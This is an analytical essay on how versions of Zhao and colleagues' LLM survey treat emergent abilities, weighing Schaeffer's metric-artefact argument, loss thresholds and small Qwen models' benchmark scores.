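| GSM8K | PaLM, 540 billion | 56.9 | Qwen2-1.5B | 58.5 |

Differences of a point or two mean little here. GPT-3 and PaLM answered GSM8K questions after eight examples written by Google's researchers, while Alibaba used its own test set-up. The GPT-3 in the table is a later version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The newer models may also have seen test questions, or close copies, during training, a problem the survey calls severe in its conclusion. Still, only enormous contamination could explain the whole gap between 58.5% and the 4.1% that PaLM scored at 8 billion parameters.

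MMLU is the most direct test of a threshold that Wei and colleagues reported in the emergence paper in 2022. They found that GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about ten billion parameters or fewer scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing. They thought that answering such questions might require scaling past that point, at least for models that cannot look things up. But Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, scores 47.5%.

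These models have few parameters but took a lot of compute to train. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's training set grew from 7 trillion tokens for Qwen2 to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. If the 1.5-billion-parameter model used all 18 trillion, its training took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, around half as many as GPT-3's. Wei's team plotted most of their curves against compute, and the MMLU result is much less surprising when plotted that way. The new scores are therefore stronger evidence against the survey's thresholds, which are all in parameters, than against Wei's.

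Compute cannot explain the GSM8K scores, though. On the same assumption about its 7 trillion tokens, Qwen2-1.5B used about a fortieth of PaLM's compute but scored slightly higher. Scores also differ widely between models of similar size, with Google's Gemma-2B getting only 17.7%. Qwen2-1.5B is also stronger on some benchmarks than others. It beats the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on GSM8K, but on BBH it gets 37.2%, about the same as the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

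The most likely explanation is the choice of training data. For Qwen2.5, Alibaba added specialised mathematics and code and cut back on repetitive web text from shops and social media. It also used models with 72 billion parameters to write some of the training text, so the success of the small Qwen2.5 models depends partly on large ones.

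## Does the survey treat emergence as real or as an artefact of measurement?

The answer depends on the version. The April 2023 version presents emergence as a fact, and the November 2023 version defends it against the objection that sudden jumps in performance come from how researchers score the tests. The 2026 journal version largely accepts that objection and drops the term. The objection explains many, but not all, of the sharp jumps in published charts, and the journal version goes further than the papers it cites.

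### Three positions

The ninth arXiv version, dated 28 April 2023, defines emergent abilities, gives three examples and mentions no dispute. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) posted the best-known objection, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, on the same day, so Zhao's group could not have answered it. But Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in their review of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that Wei's 2022 emergence paper had already considered whether all-or-nothing scoring makes progress look more sudden than it is.

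The November 2023 version of the survey added a paragraph on how emergence relates to scaling laws, which remains in the eighteenth version. In it, Zhao and colleagues call it a "popular speculation" that emergence comes partly from discontinuous metrics, citing Schaeffer's paper and the paper on BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks. They respond that users experience most results as all or nothing anyway.

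In the journal version, Zhao and colleagues write that the jumps "largely result from measurement choices and limited scale" rather than from a fundamental change in the models. They don't explain "limited scale", which may refer to small test sets or to the small number of models tested. They also say that well-trained small models now match early LLMs, and propose replacing the term "emergent abilities" with "representative abilities" or "typical abilities".

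One version cites Schaeffer's paper for a speculation, and the other cites it for the main argument. The journal version attributes the older view to "early literature" without mentioning that the survey itself had taken that view.

### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer's argument starts from scaling laws. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following a power law like Kaplan's. Because loss is a negative logarithm, the probability p of the correct token then rises smoothly too:

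p = exp(−(c/N)^a),

where c and a are positive constants. Many tests, however, count an answer as correct only if every token is right. If the answer has k tokens and the errors are independent of each other, the chance of a perfect answer is

p^k = exp(−k × (c/N)^a).

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
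|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

If only perfect answers count, the first model appears unable to do the task, while the third nearly always succeeds. A small test set makes the difference look even larger. With 100 questions, the first model has about a 91% chance of scoring zero, even though it gets half of all tokens right.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute apparent emergence mainly to the choice of metric and secondarily to small test sets. They concede that errors in real answers are not independent, so the formula is only an approximation.

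### What Schaeffer's team tested

They first tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only perfect answers counted, scores on the longer answers jumped with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, and scores improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions and again counted only perfect answers, even the smallest models did better than chance.

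For other models they relied on published BIG-Bench results. At most 5 of the 39 metrics they examined showed any sign of emergence. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Multiple-choice grade gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

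Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small Transformers that classify handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single images, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when they got credit only for classifying all three images in a set correctly.

These tests show that a metric can create a jump, but not that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer's team state that they do not claim LLMs cannot have emergent abilities. In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer went further, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The journal version's "largely" falls between these two positions.

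Berti and colleagues raise several objections, some stronger than others. They doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic ability, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. They are right about the size of the error, but the metric does show gradual change in the outputs, which is all it is needed for here.

Their complaint about prediction is more serious. Schaeffer's team say their formula matches the GPT-3 results "qualitatively", give no error bounds, and do not forecast a larger model's score from smaller ones.

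Berti's team also point to tasks where performance jumps even when scoring gives partial credit, such as French-to-English translation and a task on the periodic table. The translation result is weak evidence because it uses BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a model's output shares with a reference translation. In simulations by Schaeffer's team, BLEU scores fell sharply after a small rise in the error rate per token.

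### The survey's reply

Zhao and colleagues reply with the example of computer code, where users want a program that passes its test and care little which of two failing programs has fewer errors. That is a good reason to report pass rates, and Schaeffer's team also say that the best metric may depend on what people want. But it doesn't show that the model changes abruptly, or that nobody could have predicted the improvement. In the table above, a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 per token turns an unreliable system into a useful one, and anyone who knew the trend could have calculated the result in advance.

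Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) make this point with code in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, which the survey cites next. They share the survey's dislike of substitute metrics, because people want to know the pass rate itself, so they kept pass-or-fail scoring and measured the pass rate more finely. In their method, PassUntil, a model attempts a question until it succeeds once or twice, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts. A single success after 20,000 attempts gives an estimated pass rate of 0.005%, where an ordinary test would record zero.

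They trained two series of models on different data, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and predicted each largest model's pass rate from the smaller ones:

| Task | Training data | Predicted pass rate (%) | Actual pass rate (%) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing code) | Code | 5.987 | 5.990 | 0.05% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | Code and general text | 4.40 | 4.28 | 2.9% |
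| Date Understanding | Code and general text | 0.352 | 0.346 | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and general text | 0.311 | 0.261 | 19% |

The abstract reports only the first and smallest of these errors. The largest is on Emoji Movie, which researchers often cite as an emergent task. Even the best model passed only about 6% of the time, so the experiment covers just the bottom of the curve. Still, the survey's own example of an all-or-nothing task was predictable at this scale.

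Hu and colleagues also found evidence that favours the survey when they tested models on eight unusual in-context learning tasks, such as copying a pattern that is rare in ordinary text. On five of the tasks, the pass rate rose faster with model size than their scaling formula allows, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, which left too few data points to judge.

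They proved that a task with several reasoning steps should show the opposite pattern if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step eventually limits progress. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for one task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. This is tentative because each task had only 20 questions. But it is better support than the point about users for the survey's claim that scaling laws cannot predict in-context learning, though the survey cites the paper only for making performance more predictable.

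### The comparison with children

The same paragraph of the survey compares LLMs to children learning to speak. A child grows a little every day, but may speak only in single words for some time before starting to form simple sentences, which often surprises the parents. The daily growth is like the smooth fall in loss, and the first sentences are like an emergent ability.

In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues say that the comparison between emergence and a child's development is only an aid to understanding and that no direct evidence connects the two. The comparison is also inexact, because a child changes over time, whereas charts of emergence usually compare separate models of different sizes. A single model at successive stages of training would be a closer parallel.

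### Thresholds that remain with smoother metrics

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training in this way. They trained the models on up to three trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese counterparts), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

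To check Schaeffer's explanation, they rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart with two continuous metrics, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The threshold remained with both. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the value for a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25%. The model was becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right.

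This is the best evidence in the debate against a purely metric-based explanation, though it supports only half of the usual claim that abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, but the threshold is still hard to predict because nothing in the flat part of the curve indicates where it will come. Du's team did not repeat the check on the mathematics problems, where scoring remained all or nothing.

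Berti's team describe further experiments on both sides. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found that below a certain model size or share of biographies, models memorised almost none of the facts. The transition also appeared in the loss on new text, a continuous measure. Sun and Wang (2025), however, compared thousands of public models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. Pooling models with different training data could blur jumps that occur at different sizes, which makes this result less decisive.

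A 2026 paper by a different Zhao and colleagues, which Berti's team also summarise, offers a way to reconcile these findings. Zhao's team trained 200 to 250 small Transformers at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters. Near the critical size, the runs split into two groups, one that failed and one that succeeded. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size, but a chart with one run per size could show a sudden jump.

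Retraining parts of two small Qwen2.5 models with 80 seeds produced the split under a continuous metric as well. On this account, the jump is real for a single model, while the odds of success change gradually and perhaps predictably. Nobody has repeated the experiment with hundreds of full-size LLMs, which would be extremely expensive.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, question whether such curves can settle the matter. Drawing on complexity science, they argue that emergence requires a simpler description of what happens inside the network, one that explains the behaviour without tracking every parameter. By that standard, neither a sudden jump nor a smooth curve is enough, and both the arXiv and journal versions of the survey rely on the wrong kind of evidence.

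### Why small models do not rule out a threshold in loss

The journal version's second argument is about small models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose scores refute the idea that an ability needs some fixed number of parameters. But Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it, and a small model can reach a low loss if it trains on enough data.

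The Chinchilla formula with Besiroglu's constants illustrates this. If an ability appears at a loss of 2.0, about the level the formula predicts for Gopher, a model trained on 300 billion tokens needs about 270 billion parameters to reach it. A model trained on 18 trillion tokens needs only about 11 billion. The loss threshold is the same in both cases, but the size threshold falls by a factor of about 24.

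Du's own models show the same thing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored above chance on MMLU after long training, while models with up to 6 billion parameters stayed close to chance when trained on no more than 500 billion tokens.

More data of the same kind cannot always make up for a smaller model. Under this formula, a model with fewer than about 7 billion parameters never reaches a loss of 2.0, however much data it is trained on. Qwen2.5-1.5B still matches Gopher on MMLU, but the formula's constants apply only to DeepMind's data. Du's team acknowledge that losses are not directly comparable between models with different training texts or tokenizers.

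A threshold in loss is therefore hard to test across model families. Berti's team cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly on later tasks. Such cases suggest the threshold holds only while the data stay much the same.

### What the journal version changed and what it left

The journal version cites two works against emergence, but both make weaker claims than the sentence they are cited to support. In *Position*, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) examine five common claims about LLMs, including the claim that they have emergent properties. They say that they do not consider all five completely false, but that each has many caveats that people rarely mention.

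They caution that it is unclear whether more parameters or more training data produced the improvement, because developers of the best-known models increased both together. They would even define "large" by the amount of training text, with a minimum of about a billion tokens, which makes BERT an LLM. Zhao and colleagues still define LLMs by parameters, and cite neither Du's thresholds nor Hu's accelerated emergence in their paragraph on abilities.

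Other parts of the journal version fit the new position. "Emergent Abilities" is no longer a keyword. Zhao and colleagues now ask how predicting the next token, at scale, gives rise to general capabilities, where they previously asked why only large models have emergent abilities. They also say that researchers still poorly understand how specific abilities form. The new question is worth asking even if performance on every task turns out to improve smoothly with scale.

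"Representative abilities" is a safer term because it describes what modern models can do without implying how they came to do it. But using it removes the warning that some abilities may be impossible to predict from smaller models, even though the evidence on that point is still mixed.

The lower cut-off of several billion parameters does not quite fit the argument either, because Qwen2.5-1.5B is still too small to count as an LLM.

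The introduction has changed least and still describes in-context learning as "a capability absent in GPT-2". It also says that GPT-3's "leap in capability" led researchers to adopt the term "large language models". That may be accurate history, but it draws the same contrast between smaller and larger models that the next chapter tells readers not to call emergence. GPT-2 is also about the same size as Qwen2.5-1.5B, so size alone cannot explain why it lacked in-context learning.
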